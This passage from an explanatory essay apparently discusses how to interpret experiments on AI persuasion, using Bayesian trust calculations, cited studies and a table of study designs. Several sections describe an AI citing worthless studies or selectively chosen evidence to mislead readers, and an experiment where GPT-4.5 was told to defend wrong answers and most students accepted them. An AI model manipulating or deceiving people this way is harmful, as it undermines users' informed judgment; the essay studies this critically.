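The better argument moves her 36 points and the worthless one moves her 30, so about 84 percent of the movement doesn't depend on the argument's quality. She has still followed Bayes' rule exactly. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of trust.

| How often the reader thinks the AI is right | Belief after the worthless argument | Belief after the better argument | Quality effect (points) | Quality effect as a share of the better argument's persuasive effect |
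|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 9.2 | 48% |
| 80% | 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 7% |
| 95% | 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 | 3% |

The more the reader trusts the AI, the more it persuades her and the less the quality of its argument matters. Part of the decline in the effect of quality comes from the percentage scale, because the better argument always multiplies the odds by 1.5 but a belief close to 100 percent has little room to rise. In a large enough study of readers with 80 percent trust, the effect of quality would pass an equivalence test with a margin set at a fifth of the persuasive effect. The researchers could correctly report that quality made little difference, and every reader would still have reasoned correctly.

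The calculation assumes that a bad argument doesn't change the reader's opinion of the AI. If she noticed the argument was worthless and cut her estimate of the AI's reliability to 65 percent, she would end at 65 percent and the quality effect would be 21 points. Trust explains a null only if readers miss the flaws or have a reason not to hold them against the source. A patient might reasonably overlook a doctor's clumsy explanation, because a doctor can be good at diagnosis without being good at explaining it.

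People can also respond strongly to both source and argument. Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), analysed answers from 232 professionals who read emails in which one employee advised another. The professionals estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the second employee was to follow the advice. Their estimates rose by 20.9 points more when the adviser was reliable than when unreliable, and by 18.7 points more when the argument was strong than when weak. Labelling an email "Edited by ChatGPT" lowered the estimates by about 7 points but didn't detectably change the effect of argument quality. However, the participants were predicting someone else's decision, and they may have been more alert to a weak argument than they would be if they were receiving the advice themselves.

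A null can also have a rational explanation other than trust if both versions contain the same decisive fact. A strong message about the congestion charge might cite a careful comparison of cities, and a weak one might cite a shopkeeper's opinion, while both mention that disabled drivers pay nothing. Someone who opposed the charge only because her disabled father drives into town would change her mind for a good reason after either message.

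Readers may also be unable to tell strong evidence from weak. Suppose half of the studies people hear about give the right answer 90 percent of the time, and the other half are no better than a coin toss. A statistician who can tell them apart, and who starts out 50 percent confident in a claim, should move to 90 percent after a good study supports it and stay at 50 after a worthless one does. Someone who starts at the same point but can't tell them apart should move to 70 percent after either, because the studies are right 70 percent of the time on average. The quality effect is 40 points for the statistician and zero for the other reader, even though both respond rationally.

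An AI that cites the worthless study, knowing that readers can't tell it is worthless, would still fit Mills's description of a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. So a reader's rational response doesn't rule out manipulation by the AI or the people who instructed it.

### When is trust in an AI warranted?

The reader's 80 percent has to be about right for the kind of question and the circumstances. A chatbot that answers 80 percent of factual questions correctly is less reliable once someone has told it to argue for the congestion charge. It would then support the charge whether or not the charge works, so its support has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who knew this would stay at 50 percent after the worthless argument and move to 60 after the better one. Real readers may not discount the chatbot's support this much, though the Overt condition in the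 conspiracy study was too small to settle the question.

People can learn how much to trust an AI if they find out whether its answers were right. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 123 students discussed five science and reasoning questions with GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each. On the fifth question, the AI always disagreed with the student. In a second experiment, 128 students did the same without learning the answers. The table shows how many students in each experiment accepted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

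| AI's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 95% | 90% |
| Half correct | 80% | 88% |
| None correct | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students trusted a consistently wrong AI as much as a consistently right one. Many people who ask a chatbot about politics or diet may likewise never find out whether its answer was right. Students felt unsure about the fifth question, so these percentages would probably be lower for questions on which people have firm views.

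Trust can mislead people even when they have good reason for it. Of the students who had seen the AI answer four questions correctly, 96 percent accepted the wrong answer it argued for on the fifth. This is like Gorin's case of the man who plans a lie, except that here the students were actually told the lie. They didn't know that the researchers had told the AI which answer to defend.

Trust in the AI's word alone doesn't explain all of its influence. In a third experiment, the AI argued against correct answers that students felt confident about. Of the students who had a conversation with it, 42 percent changed their answers, compared with 17 percent of those who saw a single sentence giving its answer. The conversation may have contained convincing reasons, or it may have made the AI seem more knowledgeable.

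Researchers also shouldn't assume that people give AI special trust. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), all participants talked to GPT-4o, but researchers told them that they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. Participants changed their beliefs more when they thought they were talking to a human expert, but not when they thought they were talking to ChatGPT. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, people rated arguments on health, finance and politics as less persuasive when the label named an AI, even an expert one, instead of a comparable human. A researcher who explains a null result by trust in AI therefore needs to measure that trust.

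Some trust is clearly misplaced. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans rated the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Sound comments averaged about 3.8 whatever the label. Fallacious ones averaged 2.40 with no label and 2.53 with the label "AI", but 3.35 with the label "human". The gap between sound and fallacious comments therefore shrank from about 1.4 points with no label to 0.5 with the "human" label. Trusting an author can be a good reason to believe her conclusion, but it doesn't make a fallacy more logical. These participants seem to have let the label weaken their judgment of the reasoning, which is closer to subversion than to rational trust. However, Nahar and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

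### What a positive quality effect leaves open

Finding that strong arguments persuade more than weak ones wouldn't show that the influence was legitimate, because a strong argument may still be false. Readers who find a fabricated trial more convincing than a fabricated anecdote are responding to reasons, but the AI has still deceived them.

True evidence can also mislead. An AI might cite three sound studies supporting a drug and leave out five equally sound ones against it. Careful readers would find those three studies more convincing than three poor ones, so a quality effect would appear and might even be largest among the most careful readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about public information campaigns, which might manipulate people merely by choosing which facts to present.

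Readers may also respond to how the strong version frames the facts, as well as to its length or fluency. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor who wants to discourage a patient from a treatment tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90 percent survive, and she turns it down. The two statements give the same information, so any difference in their effect comes from the framing and not from better reasons.

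A quality effect can also be real but small. If the weak version has most of the strong version's persuasive effect, the difference in argument quality leaves most of the persuasion unexplained.

### What different patterns leave open

Researchers can narrow down these explanations by comparing readers who have little at stake with readers who have a lot. Each cell in the table gives invented average attitudes after no message, the weak version and the strong version.

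| Little at stake | Much at stake | Readings that remain open | Extra measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 60 | 50, 52, 64 | Readers with little at stake trusted the source or relied on a cue such as length | Vary the source's reliability and the length of the message |
| 50, 60, 60 | 50, 60, 60 | Trust, a shared decisive fact, flaws that readers can't detect, or influence that doesn't work through reasons | Add a bare assertion and a version without the shared fact, and teach some readers to spot the flaws |
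| 50, 60, 60 | 50, 50, 50 | Readers with much at stake found fault with both versions, or would have resisted any message | Ask for listed thoughts and compare them by prior opinion |
| 50, 52, 60 | 50, 52, 60 | Readers weighed the reasons or preferred the strong version's style, and its claims may be false | Put the good reasons in the weak version's style and the reverse, and check the facts |
| 50, 52, 60 | 50, 60, 60 | Readers with little at stake went by style, while the others found a fact in both versions that mattered to them | Exchange the styles, and ask readers which reasons they recall |
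| 50, 45, 50 | 50, 40, 50 | Poor reasons put readers off, but good ones didn't persuade them | Test a stronger message, since there is no persuasion to explain yet |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. Researchers could start by randomly assigning readers to an AI with a good or a bad record and showing them how often it had been right about similar questions. If trust explains the null, the AI with the bad record should persuade less with both the strong and the weak version. The quality effect should also grow, as it does in the Bayesian example, from 5.7 points at 80 percent trust to 10 points at 50 percent. It may not grow if the strong version relies on statistics that readers can't check, because readers who stop trusting the AI will also doubt its statistics.

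A bare assertion, such as a sentence saying that the AI supports the charge, shows how much the source persuades people without any argument. If the weak version persuades no better than the assertion, the source alone may explain its effect. If the weak version does better, something in its text is persuading people, which could be a fact it shares with the strong version or just the appearance of having reasons.

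Asking readers to recall the reasons can show whether they noticed a shared fact, but not whether it changed their minds. In the 1981 experiment, students who remembered more of the arguments didn't agree with them more. A better test is to ask readers which reason mattered most to them, tell some of them truthfully that it is false or irrelevant, and then ask for their attitude again. If that reason persuaded them, their attitudes should move back towards where they started.

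The case for subversion would be much stronger if all these tests came out against the innocent explanations. Readers would know that the AI was usually wrong and could point out the flaws in its weak version when asked, and the two versions would share no important facts. If the weak version still moved these readers by 10 points, neither its reasons nor rational trust would explain why. To decide whether anyone had manipulated them, we would also need to know the AI's instructions and why someone chose them.
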